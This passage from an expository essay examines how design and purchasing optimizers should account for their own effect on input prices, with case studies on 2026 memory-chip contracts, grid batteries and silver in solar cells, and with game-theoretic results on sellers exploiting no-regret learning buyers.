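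In September, *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who put the share of capacity set aside for long-term contracts at about 70% for Samsung and SK hynix, 60% for Micron and 50% for the NAND maker Kioxia. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) repeated the "up to 70%" figure in October. The makers themselves were more cautious. Samsung said it was nearing a goal of 60–70% by 2030, and SK hynix said it had contracts for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028 (The Korea Daily, *memory semiconductor LTA*, 2026). The contracts Micron had signed by June covered about 20% of its DRAM and a third of its NAND. The 70% figure probably includes capacity that makers were holding for deals still under negotiation.

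### Why the price rise doesn't reveal the supply elasticity

Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026 seem to provide a simple measure of how DRAM supply responds to price. Revenue rose 369%, to 4.69 times its earlier level, while shipments rose about 4%. Dividing 4.69 by 1.04 gives an average price about 4.5 times as high, and a supply elasticity below 0.03.

But the two percentages cover different periods. The revenue growth is measured from a year earlier, while the 4% is growth over the previous quarter, as 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) specifies. Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a low-to-mid-twenties percentage over 2026. If shipments grew 23%, the average price was about 3.8 times as high as a year earlier, and the implied elasticity is 0.15. For NAND, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports annual growth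 of about 400% in revenue and 14% in shipments, which implies an average price 4.4 times its earlier level and an elasticity of 0.09.

Even the corrected elasticities are unreliable, because the average price depends on which products makers sold. Revenue from DDR memory, the ordinary kind in servers and PCs, was six times as high as a year earlier. HBM revenue only about doubled, perhaps partly because SK hynix had finished its main talks over 2026 HBM supply in October 2025, before most of the surge. The average also combines old and new contracts. At 48 dollars, a 16-gigabit chip costs 3 dollars a gigabit, whereas DRAM as a whole averaged 1.90 dollars.

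Supply would have grown even without the higher price. In October 2025, SK hynix already expected its DRAM shipments to rise by more than 20% in 2026. If the whole industry had similar plans, hardly any of the 23% growth was a response to the higher price, and the true short-run elasticity of supply could be close to zero.

A single buyer would have even more trouble using these numbers. Cloud companies, phone makers and speculative buyers all acted at once, so the price rise reflects their combined demand and is weak evidence of what would have happened if one of them had ordered 10% less. To estimate that, the buyer would need to know its residual supply, including how quickly the others would have taken whatever it gave up. Because sellers were rationing, some buyers couldn't get more at the quoted price. They may also have exaggerated their needs, since a buyer that expects to receive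 65% of its request has a reason to ask for 154 units when it needs 100. SK hynix said that requests for HBM were more than double what it could supply, but some of that demand might disappear if customers had to pay for everything they requested.

### Ways to buy

Buying on the spot market, for immediate delivery at today's price, commits the buyer to no future purchases. This suits an optimizer that may change its design next month or expects prices to fall. A large buyer needs a response curve rather than the single price that is enough for a small one, and the curve changes when other buyers sign contracts. If contracts cover 70% of DRAM output, a company that uses 5% of all DRAM and buys it on the spot market makes 17% of spot purchases. With the elasticities of 0.5 used earlier, its marginal outlay rises from 5% to 18% above the price, although its order is the same size. TechInsights'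 *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) notes that large buyers are relying less on the spot market, which leaves it thinner for everyone else.

In a tender, the buyer announces what it wants and sellers submit competing bids. The attraction is that sellers reveal something about their costs without the buyer having to study them. In the standard model, the price is on average the second-lowest cost among the bidders. If n sellers have costs spread evenly between 80 and 120 dollars, that comes to

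average price = 80 + 80/(n + 1)

which is 87 dollars with ten bidders, 100 with three and 107 with two. A buyer can choose the lowest bid knowing nothing but the prices. It needs more knowledge to decide in advance which bids would be too high, or to notice that the sellers have agreed on their bids beforehand. Tenders also depend on sellers wanting the work. When they have already allocated next year's output, the buyers are the ones competing.

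A long-term contract secures the quantity and limits the price. Suppose the contract has a floor of 40 dollars and a ceiling of 100. The buyer saves 50 dollars a unit if the market price reaches 150 and overpays by 20 if it falls to 20. To choose between this contract and the spot market, the optimizer has to forecast prices and its own demand, but it doesn't need a model of the seller. If it signs a take-or-pay contract, it must pay for the agreed volume whether or not it uses it. Its designs should then price each unit within that volume at zero, or at the resale price if the unit can be resold.

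Negotiating the contract is harder because each maker adjusts its terms to the customer, so two buyers asking for the same quantity may get different prices and deposits. *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Micron's price ceilings exist partly because its biggest customers pushed back. To know how hard to bargain, a buyer needs a counterparty model that estimates how much the seller values a guaranteed customer.

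The buyer can also help pay for new capacity, which is one of the few choices that can increase the total supply. This may cost little compared with a shortage. Micron will return its customers' 18 billion dollars in cash deposits later in the contracts, so at 5% interest the deposits cost those customers about 900 million dollars a year. But a deposit made during a shortage will do little to relieve it soon. Samsung said that extra investment in 2027 would add little to its output in 2028. The buyer also has to judge whether the seller will build, and for whom. SK hynix and Samsung both planned to adjust the pace of their expansion, after earlier booms in memory chips had ended in gluts and collapsing prices. Unless the contract reserves the new output for the buyer, the new factory also lowers the price for rivals who contributed nothing, and the buyer would need to predict what those rivals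 will do.

A second source is another supplier whose product the buyer has tested and can use. It protects the buyer against a fire or strike at one factory, and setting it up takes mostly engineering knowledge. The buyer may have to relax its requirements so that more products qualify. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026), a company blog post, says that Nvidia lowered the speed it required of HBM4 by 13% for this reason. But a second source gives little protection against a shortage that affects every supplier, as DRAM buyers discovered.

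Staggered orders avoid a jump in demand and let the buyer adjust its plans between orders, but they cost more in a rising market. If the price rises 20% a quarter regardless of what the buyer does, four equal quarterly orders cost 34% more than buying everything at the first quarter's price. Ignoring storage costs, ordering everything at once is cheaper unless it raises the price by more than 34%. A response curve that includes time is enough for this comparison if sellers treat each order separately. However, a supplier that knows the buyer is building a thousand identical data halls can anticipate the remaining orders after the first, and may raise its price immediately.

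### Where the response curve stops existing

With one or two sellers, the price can change even when the quantity stays the same. Suppose a factory can make a part for 60 dollars, but another customer would pay it 80 for the same production time. It won't accept less than 80. The buyer could manage without the part by redesigning its product, at a cost of 140 dollars a unit, so it won't pay more than 140. Any price between these limits leaves both sides better off than walking away. Economists often describe the result as

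price = s + β(b − s)

where s is the least the seller would accept, b is the most the buyer would pay, and β is the seller's share of the gain. If they split the gain equally, β is ½ and the price is 110 dollars.

Now suppose the buyer qualifies a second source that would charge 100. The buyer won't pay the factory more than that, so b falls to 100 and the price to 90, even if the second source never sells a part. If instead the factory's other customer raises its offer to 130, the price becomes 135. The buyer wants the same number of parts in all three cases. A curve fitted to its past orders would reflect only old negotiations, and would be wrong as soon as either side's alternatives changed.

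When a buyer and seller bargain over both price and quantity, marginal outlay also no longer needs to determine how much is bought. The two parties can agree on the quantity at which one more unit is worth what it costs to make, and use the total payment to divide the profit. A monopsonist buys less than that, which wastes some of the gains from trade.

A buyer facing a single seller can still use a response curve if the seller publishes a fixed schedule of prices and refuses to negotiate, because the buyer can treat that schedule as the curve. Having several sellers doesn't guarantee that a curve exists, because the number of sellers with unsold output matters more than the total number. The industry sources who described the rationing of DRAM thought that NAND buyers had somewhat more room to bargain because there are more NAND suppliers, yet NAND prices rose more than fourfold.

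A buyer can sometimes manage with a rough idea of the lowest price a seller would accept. Suppose a part is worth 120 dollars to the buyer, and the seller's lowest price is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120. If the buyer can make only one offer, its best offer is 100 dollars. The seller accepts half the time, and the buyer gains 10 dollars on average. If the buyer knew the seller's lowest price, it could offer that price every time and gain 20 dollars on average. Earning the extra 10 dollars requires knowledge of that particular seller, such as its costs and how full its order book is. A builder who wants to keep such knowledge out of the optimizer could accept the lower average gain, but the buyer would then go without the part half the time.

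## Designing a product when the design changes its own input prices

The memory-chip buyers in the previous section mostly knew what they needed and had to decide how to buy it. A design optimizer can also change what it needs. Its design determines its orders, the orders move prices, and the prices affect which design is cheapest.

### Two materials for one product

Suppose a product needs 200 units of material, in any mixture of A and B. Material B costs 12 dollars a unit however much the optimizer buys. Material A costs 10 + 0.02q dollars a unit if the optimizer buys q units of it.

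A committed price taker sees A at 10 dollars and B at 12, and designs the whole product around A. Its own order raises the price of A to 14 dollars, so it pays 2,800 dollars. It would have paid 2,400 dollars for a product made entirely of B.

A re-quoting price taker swings back and forth, like the library that had good substitutes for its textbook. When A costs 14 dollars, it switches to B and pays 2,400 dollars in total. When A's price has fallen to 10 dollars, it switches back and pays 2,800. If its operators damp the swings by letting it move only a tenth of the way towards whichever material looks cheaper, it ends up alternating between about 95 and 105 units of A. If the steps keep shrinking, it settles at 100 units, where A costs 12 dollars, the same as B, and the bill is 2,400.

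The damped optimizer has therefore gained nothing from A, because it kept buying A until the price advantage over B had gone. To find the best plan, we have to minimize the whole bill:

(10 + 0.02q)q + 12(200 − q) = 2,400 − 2q + 0.02q²

The minimum is at q = 50, where the marginal outlay on A is 10 + 0.04 × 50 = 12 dollars, which equals the price of B.

| Plan | Units of A | Price of A | Total bill |
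|---|---|---|---|
| Committed price taker | 200 | $14 | $2,800 |
| Re-quoting, with damping | 100 | $12 | $2,400 |
| Best plan | 50 | $11 | $2,350 |

The best plan requires only one extra piece of information, the slope of 0.02, which the optimizer could estimate from its own orders using the methods given earlier. This plan costs 16% less than the committed price taker's, but only 2% less than using B alone.

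A rough estimate of the slope is good enough, although it is safer to guess too high than too low. An optimizer that uses an estimate of 0.04 buys 25 units of A and still gets three-quarters of the possible $50 saving. If the estimate is 0.01, it buys 100 units and saves nothing.

If the optimizer's orders move the prices of both materials, it needs a slope for each. Suppose the price of B is 12 dollars plus 1 cent for each unit bought. The best plan is then 100 units of each, with A at 12 dollars and B at 13. The design uses as much B as A, even though B is more expensive, because one more unit of either would add 14 dollars to the bill. Orders for A might also push other buyers towards B and raise its price. With 50 materials, the optimizer could need up to 2,500 slopes, one for the effect of each order on each price. These would be hard to estimate, but they still describe only quantities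 and prices.

### Putting the market inside the search

The most direct method is to replace each fixed price in the cost formula with a function of the quantity bought:

cost(x) = p₁(q₁(x)) × q₁(x) + … + pₙ(qₙ(x)) × qₙ(x)

If each price rises linearly with its own quantity, the bill is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the quantities. If the engineering constraints are also convex, a standard solver will find the single lowest point. Volume discounts can create several low points, and the solver may stop at one that isn't the lowest. For example, a solver that starts from a design without any A may leave A out because the first few units are expensive, even though a discount would make A worthwhile at a larger quantity.

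The other method is a two-level problem. The upper level chooses the design, and the lower level calculates how the market settles in response. Suppose that sellers of A supply 30p units at a price of p, and that the other buyers want 500 − 20p units. The optimizer then has to

minimize pq + 12(200 − q)

subject to 30p = 500 − 20p + q

The second line requires supply to equal demand. Solving it for p gives p = 10 + 0.02q, so the answer is still 50 units of A, and the market model provides no information beyond the slope.

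A two-level model would help if the optimizer were about to place an order much larger than any before. Suppose the sellers can't make more than 345 units, and they reach that limit when the optimizer buys 75. Every further unit has to come from other buyers, so each one raises the price by 0.05 instead of 0.02. A curve fitted to smaller orders would miss this change, but a two-level model that included the sellers' capacity would predict it. The optimizer could know the capacity of the factories without knowing anything about the people who run them.

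In larger problems, the lower level may itself be an optimization. For example, a grid operator may choose the cheapest set of power stations, or several rival firms may each set prices to maximize profit. Modellers often replace each of these decisions with its first-order conditions, the equations that hold where a small change would bring no improvement. They add these equations to the upper level as constraints and solve both levels together. If the lower level contains rival firms, the equations include each firm's assumed aims and costs, so the optimizer has a simple counterparty model.

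### When a designer can ignore competitors

So far the product's sales have been fixed, but engineers who also want to predict sales have to make an assumption about how competitors will react to a new product. Shiau and Michalek (2009), in *Should Designers Worry About Market Systems?*, sort design models into three classes. In Class I, competitors are absent or never react. In Class II, they change their prices but keep their designs, which is probably realistic in the short run for products that take years to develop. In Class III, they change both.

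A Class I model can be badly wrong about profits. *Design for Market Systems* (Michalek, 2008) reports case studies of pain relievers, bathroom scales and angle grinders in which ignoring competitors' price changes overstated expected profit by as much as 80%. But a firm with a poor profit forecast may still have chosen the right design. Shiau and Michalek prove that, under one common model of demand, the best design doesn't depend on prices or competitors.

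In that model, called the logit, each product has a score v, and each customer adds a random personal element to every score and buys the product with the highest total. The share of customers who choose product j is

exp(vⱼ) / (exp(v₀) + exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + …)

where v₀ is the score for buying nothing. The theorem requires the score to be linear in price:

v = u(x) − kp

Here u(x) is the appeal of the design's features and k is the weight that customers put on each dollar.

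A simple case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a better engine costs a carmaker 400 dollars more per car, and customers value it at 500. The maker can fit the engine and raise the price by 500 dollars. The car's score stays the same, so it sells just as many as before and earns 100 dollars more on each. This works whatever competitors charge and however many cars the maker sells. In general, the maker should choose the design that maximizes

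u(x)/k − c(x)

which is what the features are worth to customers in dollars, minus the cost of making one car. Shiau and Michalek reach the same condition by writing down the first-order conditions for price and for design and substituting one into the other, after which the prices and the competitors' designs drop out. If the condition has only one solution, all the makers choose the same design and compete purely on price. (The model gives them identical costs and no brand loyalty.) It also makes no difference whether they sell through their own shops, dealers or a retailer that stocks every make.

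This result is encouraging for a builder who wants to keep knowledge of people out of an optimizer. The system would need figures for what customers will pay for each feature, but no information about competitors or retailers. Another team could supply the customer figures.

The theorem fails when customers' tastes differ systematically. Suppose half would pay $700 for the better engine and half only $300. No single price increase leaves both groups as willing to buy as before. Whether the engine is worth fitting depends on which group the maker is mainly selling to, which in turn depends on its price, its competitors and the retailer's markup.

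### The car study

Shiau and Michalek tested how much this matters with a model of two carmakers selling small cars. Each maker chose its wholesale price, engine size and a gear ratio. A vehicle simulator calculated fuel economy and acceleration, and the customers' preferences came from a 1980 study of car buyers. In one version of the model, all customers put the same weights on price, fuel economy and acceleration, while in the other the weights varied between customers. The table gives engine size as a multiple of a 102-kilowatt base engine.

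| Who sells the cars | Retail price, same tastes | Engine, same tastes | Retail price, varied tastes | Engine, varied tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The makers' own shops | $13,168 | 1.54 | $17,083 | 2.15 |
| A separate dealer for each make | $16,593 | 1.54 | $27,062 | 2.26 |
| Two retailers stocking both makes | $16,831 | 1.54 | $26,654 and $75,471 | 2.24 |
| One retailer stocking both makes | $29,678 | 1.54 | $304,608 | 2.76 |

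When customers all have the same tastes, the engine is identical in every row, as the theorem predicts, even though the highest price is more than double the lowest. When tastes vary, the engine changes too. In the last row, a monopoly retailer charges so much that only customers who hardly care about money still buy. They get a larger engine that does 13.5 miles per gallon, compared with 16.9 for the car sold in the makers' own shops.

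The predicted price of 304,608 dollars for a small car is unrealistic. Shiau and Michalek warn that it depends on extending the preference data far beyond any price in the original market, and on the assumed shape of the distribution of tastes. Without that row, the engines under varied tastes differ by only 5%. The choice of demand model made a much bigger difference. Even the smallest engine under varied tastes is 40% larger than the one under uniform tastes. In this example, a designer would gain more from better data on customers than from knowing who will sell the car.

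The study also shows that two-level methods can return a false equilibrium. With two retailers and varied consumer tastes, the solver found a point where both makers sold identical cars at identical prices. This point satisfied every first-order condition but wasn't an equilibrium. Shiau and Michalek caught the error by optimizing each firm's decisions separately while holding the others fixed. Without this check, an optimizer could base a design on a market outcome that wouldn't last.

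### Why the theorem doesn't cover a buyer that moves prices

In Shiau and Michalek's equations, the cost of making one more car depends on its design but not on how many the maker builds. The proof therefore doesn't cover a maker whose orders raise the price of its materials, a case they don't discuss.

The two materials from the start of this section show how the result can fail. Suppose each item sold contains one unit of material, and customers can't tell A from B. A maker that sells 40 items should use only A, because even the last unit adds less than 12 dollars to its bill. A maker that sells 200 should use A in 50 of them and B in the rest. If a competitor cuts its price and the maker's sales fall from 200 to 100, the share of its products containing A should rise from a quarter to a half. The competitor's price changes the best design even though all the customers have the same tastes.

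Part of the theorem still holds, because the argument about the better engine works for a fixed number of items if we use the average cost of making that many. Competitors and retailers can therefore affect the best design only through the number of items sold and the price curve for the materials. If customers are uniform, an optimizer with a good sales forecast and a response curve could still choose the right design without knowing what the forecast is based on. This would be harder if competitors also used material A, because each of their redesigns would shift the curve.

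### Batteries that narrow their own price gap

A grid battery makes money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. A large battery raises the low price when it charges and lowers the high price when it discharges, which shrinks the price gap it profits from.

Suppose the evening price is 30 dollars per megawatt-hour above the night price, and each gigawatt of batteries narrows the gap by 5 dollars. The batteries themselves cost 10 dollars per megawatt-hour delivered, and no energy is lost. A price taker expects every battery to make a profit of 20 dollars per megawatt-hour, so it builds as many as the site or the bank allows. With K gigawatts, the profit from an hour of discharge is actually

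1,000K × (20 − 5K)

which is largest at 2 gigawatts, where it comes to 20,000 dollars. At 4 gigawatts the profit has vanished.

*Estimating the Value of Electricity Storage in PJM* (Sioshansi, Denholm and colleagues, 2009) made this calculation with real prices from 2002 to 2007 for PJM, a grid that then served about 51 million people in the eastern United States. With fixed hourly prices, the best schedule runs the battery at full power whenever it runs, unless it is nearly full or empty. For a 1-gigawatt battery, Sioshansi and colleagues fitted a straight line for each month relating the electricity price to the amount generated, and included it in the objective. The best schedule then limited the battery's use in some hours to protect profit. On one Friday morning in 2006, the battery didn't run at all, although it would have run with fixed prices.

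Its value was about 10% below the fixed-price figure in the last three years, and more than 20% below it in some earlier ones. PJM had expanded, so 1 gigawatt fell from 2.8% of the average load in 2002 to 1.2% in 2007. These reductions assume an operator that accounts perfectly for its own effect on prices. An operator that followed the fixed-price schedule would have earned even less.

Both calculations also assume that the operator knows the next two weeks' prices or loads. Sioshansi and colleagues dropped this assumption for a small 12-hour battery and repeated the schedule that would have been best in the previous two weeks. The battery still earned about 85% or more of what it would have earned with perfect foresight. So by 2007, a 1-gigawatt battery's effect on prices probably mattered about as much as relying on a crude forecast.

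To size the battery, a designer would use the same model to compare durations. In 2007, a 1-gigawatt battery would have earned 47.3 million dollars with four hours of storage, 64.9 million with eight and 73.7 million with sixteen. The second four hours would have added 17.6 million dollars that year, and the next eight only 8.8 million. The designer can compare these gains with the cost of the extra cells.

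The price line is fairly easy to estimate in this market because electricity users hardly respond to hourly prices, so changes in load trace out the generators' supply curve. But the slope can change within days. PJM's load was similar on 25 August and 1 September 2005, but Hurricane Katrina disrupted gas supplies between those dates and the line became much steeper. The amount a 1-gigawatt, eight-hour battery could have earned in a day rose from $345,000 to $590,000. An optimizer still using the August slope would have got the wrong answer, even with the right kind of curve.

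The battery also affects consumers and generators, who have no part in its design. In the 2007 calculation for eight hours of storage, consumers gained 27.3 million dollars a year from lower peak prices, and generators lost 23.4 million. A private owner has no reason to count either amount, so it may build too little storage and use it too cautiously. A public body could use the same price line to add both amounts to its objective.

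More recent work, such as Chen and colleagues' study of a wind farm's battery, replaces the straight line with a simulation of the grid. Their largest battery would earn only 36% of what was forecast with fixed prices. This shortfall is far bigger than the one in PJM, but the battery's effect on prices caused only part of it.

### Silver in solar cells

Solar cells carry their current through fine printed lines of metal, usually silver. According to Kitco News' *Silver's solar paradox* (2026), solar makers used about 82 million ounces of silver in 2020 and 197 million in 2024. Silver supply barely responds to such growth in demand. *Silver Supply and Demand in the Crosshairs of Record Prices*, a presentation for the London bullion market's trade body, the LBMA, reports that 28% of mined silver comes from primary silver mines. Most of the rest is a by-product of mining lead, zinc, copper or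 gold, so its output depends mainly on the prices of those metals. The Silver Institute's *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year* (2026) reports that mine output rose by only 3% in 2025 while the average silver price rose by 42%, and that much of the extra silver came from copper mines in Peru and a new mine in Russia.

Makers responded by redesigning their cells. Chou reports in *From Volatility to Value* that TOPCon cells, now the most common type, needed more than 25 milligrams of silver per watt in 2019 and 9 milligrams by the end of 2024. The makers printed finer lines, removed the wide strips that collected current from those lines, and replaced some of the pure silver with silver-coated copper.

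These savings eventually outweighed the growth in solar installations. Solar makers used 186.6 million ounces in 2025, about 16.5% of all silver demand. *Silver market remains resilient despite price volatility and weakening industrial demand* (Christensen, 2026) reports forecasts for 2026 of 640 million ounces for all industrial demand and 492 million without solar, which leaves 148 million for solar. That is just under 14% of the 1.08 billion ounces of total demand forecast in EconoTimes' *Silver Rebounds as Fed Outlook Meets a 5% Demand Forecast Decline* (2026).

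As a rough estimate, a cut of about 38 million ounces would lower the price by around 8% if supply is fixed and other buyers have the elasticity of 0.5 used in earlier sections. The price actually fell 60%, from a record of more than $121 an ounce in late January 2026 to $48.58 in mid-November. Christensen attributes the fall mainly to bond yields, a stronger dollar and changing expectations about interest rates. Investors had also driven much of the earlier rise. A solar maker that knew exactly how its own purchases affect the price would have foreseen almost none of this rise and fall.

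On the same assumptions, the solar industry's marginal outlay on silver in 2025 was about 40% above the price, but for a company that bought a tenth of the industry's silver it was only 3.4% above. Such a company could reasonably treat the price as fixed when designing its cells. If it uses less silver, most of the benefit from the lower price goes to its competitors and to other users of silver, so the industry will tend to save less silver than would be best for it as a whole.

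Makers could also give up silver altogether. *银价疯涨，亏损500亿的光伏行业要拆“定时炸弹”* (正解局, 2026) reports that silver paste made up over 30% of a cell's cost by the end of 2025. It adds that the manufacturer Aiko already makes gigawatts of silver-free cells a year by plating them with copper, but that the equipment is expensive. In July 2026, *LONGi’s alloy metallisation rollout charts technological route out of PV industry slump* (Willis, 2026) reported that LONGi, another large Chinese manufacturer, was introducing an alloy in place of silver.

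The value of such a switch depends on the silver price and on how much silver the cell would otherwise use. At 120 dollars an ounce and 9 milligrams per watt, the silver costs 3.5 cents per watt, which is the most a maker could save by eliminating it. Kitco News expects mainstream cells to need less than 5 milligrams by 2027. At 5 milligrams and November's price, the silver costs only 0.8 cents per watt. A company that ordered copper-plating equipment in January counting on 3.5 cents would have overestimated the saving more than fourfold, partly because its own engineers and everyone else's were learning to use less silver. Solar makers had become more cautious about switching to copper by December, according to *Silver Gets a Little Breathing Room in Solar Panels*, from the investment column The Silver Engineer (2026).

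## Deciding whether sellers and rivals must be modelled

A response curve summarizes how a market reacted to one way of buying. An optimizer can rely on the curve as long as sellers and rivals would react the same way to whatever the optimizer does next. If they notice that the optimizer has changed how it buys and adjust their own behaviour, the curve can fail even if it fitted every past order.

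### When the curve depends on the buyer's policy

Suppose a builder has always ordered steel at irregular intervals, as projects came up. Its response curve correctly shows that each extra tonne in an order raises the price of the whole order by half a cent a tonne, and that the price is back to normal a month later. The builder now needs 10,000 tonnes. According to the curve, a single order would cost 500,000 dollars more than at the normal price, while ten monthly orders of 1,000 tonnes would cost only 50,000 dollars more in total, so the optimizer splits the order.

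The first two months go as predicted. By then the mill's sales manager has realized that eight more orders are coming, and quotes for them as a single order of 8,000 tonnes. The builder ends up paying 330,000 dollars above the normal price. Unlike the old orders, the new ones let the mill predict what comes next. Randomly varying the old orders, the most dependable way to estimate a slope, wouldn't have revealed this in advance, because it changes the quantities but not the overall pattern.

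Let π be the optimizer's policy, the rule it uses to choose its orders. The price is then p(q, π), and the builder had estimated p(q, old policy). In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made the same point about governments. Economists had estimated relationships such as the one between inflation and unemployment, and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people's decisions depend on the policy they expect, so these relationships will generally shift when the policy does. If unemployment has been low in years of surprisingly high inflation, a government can't keep it low by planning high inflation every year, because workers and firms will come to expect high inflation and set wages accordingly.

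The Lucas critique doesn't prove that an optimizer needs a counterparty model. The builder could try the new policy and then re-estimate the curve. Even in this example, the builder still pays less than it would have for a single order. With a model of the mill, it could have predicted the higher quotes before placing the first order. The value of that prediction depends on whether the counterparties can work out the policy and gain by responding to it.

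### A seller that exploits a learning buyer

A seller who knows the rule a buyer uses to learn from past purchases can plan against it. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item in each of many rounds. The item's value to the buyer varies randomly between rounds. The buyer bids before learning what the seller will charge, which can't be more than the bid.

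The buyer follows a "mean-based" rule, nearly always picking the bid with the best average past reward for an item of that value. Many standard learning algorithms work this way. They also have low regret, meaning that over many rounds they earn almost as much as the best fixed choice of bid for each value would have earned.

In the paper's main example, converted to dollars, the item is worth 25 dollars in half the rounds, 50 in a quarter of them and 100 in the rest. The average is 50 dollars, so 1,200 items are worth 60,000 dollars. A seller with a fixed price can collect at most 30,000 dollars, whether by selling every item at 25 dollars, half of them at 50 or a quarter at 100.

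Suppose the seller accepts only bids of 0, which never win, and bids of 100, which always win. The winning bid costs the buyer nothing in the first 600 rounds and 100 dollars in each of the last 600.

| Value of the item | Gain per round while it is free | Loss per round at $100 | When the buyer stops bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $25 | $75 | After round 800 |
| $50 | $50 | $50 | At the end |
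| $100 | $100 | $0 | Never |

When the item is worth 50 dollars, the buyer keeps paying 100 dollars for it because its average reward from bidding remains positive until the last round. The seller collects 20,000 dollars between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer takes every item, and another 20,000 in the remaining rounds, when it takes half of them. The 40,000-dollar total is a third more than the best fixed price would bring.

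With more bids to choose from, and free and expensive periods carefully staggered among them, the seller can do better still. Braverman and colleagues prove that against any mean-based buyer, and for any ε above zero, some selling scheme earns at least

(1 − ε) × average value × T − o(T)

over T rounds, where o(T) is an amount that becomes negligible compared with T. In the example, this is nearly all of the 60,000 dollars. The seller can fix the whole scheme in advance, without knowing which mean-based algorithm the buyer uses or how often each value occurs. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, extended the result to several buyers competing for each item, though they call their auction "fairly impractical".

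The scheme works only because the buyer bids before it knows the price. A purchasing system that receives a firm quote of 100 dollars for a part worth 50 can refuse it. But buyers often choose a supplier based on its record and learn the full cost only after delivery charges, order changes and repairs. If a supplier is 10% cheaper than its competitors for two years and then 10% more expensive, a system that ranks suppliers by their average cost to date will stay with it for almost two more years.

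A buyer that never bids more than the item is worth reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the winner pays its bid, and the seller always accepts bids of 50 dollars but accepts bids of 25 only after round 400. When the item is worth 100 dollars, the buyer keeps bidding 50 to the end because that bid has the better record, even though 25 would have won every item in the last 800 rounds. The seller collects 35,000 dollars.

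Braverman and colleagues also designed a learning rule that removes the seller's advantage. When an item is worth 50 dollars to the buyer, the buyer also compares its results with what it would have earned by acting as it does when the item is worth 25. In the first scheme, a buyer acting that way would stop bidding at round 800 and earn more. If the buyer has low regret towards such alternatives, the seller can earn only about as much as it would from the best fixed price.

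### Protection without a model of the seller

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) extend the analysis from sales to any repeated game between two players with a finite number of options. They compare the exploiting player's earnings with its Stackelberg value, which is the most it could get per round by committing to a fixed, possibly random, strategy while the other player responds as well as it can. For the seller above, this is the revenue from the best fixed price. A player can always get about that much against a learner with low regret by repeating the fixed strategy.

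*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a small game in which a player can get much more by misleading a mean-based learner. That player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed strategy earns the leader more than 0, but playing Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500 earns it 980. In the first half, the learner plays Left and earns a total of 10. Ten rounds of Down cancel that gain, and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 a round, but Middle's total over all rounds so far is about −490 and doesn't recover until the end. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 490 rounds, which earn the leader its 980.

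The learner finishes with a total of 0, and no single option would have done better over the whole game, so it has no regret in the usual sense. Swap regret is a stricter measure. It is calculated by taking the rounds in which the learner chose each option, finding how much more the best replacement would have earned in those rounds, and adding up the results. Here Middle would have earned 490 in the rounds when the learner played Right, so the swap regret is 490. An algorithm that keeps swap regret low has a separate record for those rounds, so it would soon move to Middle, where the leader loses 2 a round.

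Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with low swap regret limits the other player to its Stackelberg value, apart from an amount that becomes negligible over time. If the learner's swap regret is low, then in the rounds where it chose Right, Right must have been close to the best response to the other player's average behaviour in those rounds. The other player could have committed to that average behaviour from the start, so it earned hardly more than its Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same argument applies to the learner's other options.

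A learner can achieve low swap regret using only its own choices and payoffs, and a standard conversion can turn any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. An optimizer can therefore protect itself without modelling the seller, even if the seller has studied it. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. For any learner without it, there is some game in which an opponent can do much better than its Stackelberg value.

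The protection may also help keep a response curve valid. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), an opponent facing such a learner can do about as well as possible by playing nearly the same strategy every round. A seller would then have little reason to keep changing how it sets prices.

But the Stackelberg value can be high, as when a seller charges a monopoly price. A buyer with a model of the seller can sometimes do better than by responding well to the current price. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) describes sellers who use past bids to set their auction rules. A buyer who understands this can bid lower today to get better terms later, whereas a rule that only minimizes swap regret doesn't search for such opportunities.

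### Where the protection is incomplete

These guarantees take many rounds to become useful. For one standard algorithm, Hartline gives an upper limit on average regret of

2h√(ln k / n)

where h is the range of possible payoffs, k is the number of options and n is the number of rounds. With three options, the limit is 21% of the payoff range after 100 rounds and 2.1% after 10,000. Swap regret is never smaller than ordinary regret, so its guarantees can't be tighter than the true regret. A company that places one order a month needs more than eight years to reach 100 rounds.

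A learner that is nearly indifferent between two options can also give the leader much more than it loses itself. In another of Hartline's games, the learner loses only ε when it makes the choice that earns the leader 1. If the learner's average swap regret is r, the leader can get r/ε a round instead of nothing. For example, if the choice earns the leader $1, ε is 1 cent and r is half a cent, the leader can get 50 cents a round. A supplier competing for a buyer's orders might care a great deal about that 50 cents, even though the buyer would hardly notice losing half a cent.

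Exploiting a learner can also be slow. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs mean-based learners against which an opponent needs exponentially many rounds even to approach its Stackelberg value.

A rival can gain more from exploiting a learning bidder when the learner's value for the item is private and varies. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, consider two bidders in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. One bidder knows that the other is a mean-based learner. If the learner's value is fixed and public, the informed bidder can't earn more than its Stackelberg value, but if the value is private and varies, it can earn much more in some auctions. A design optimizer's values are usually private and varying, because what a part is worth to it changes with each project and its operators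 would rather not publish the figure.

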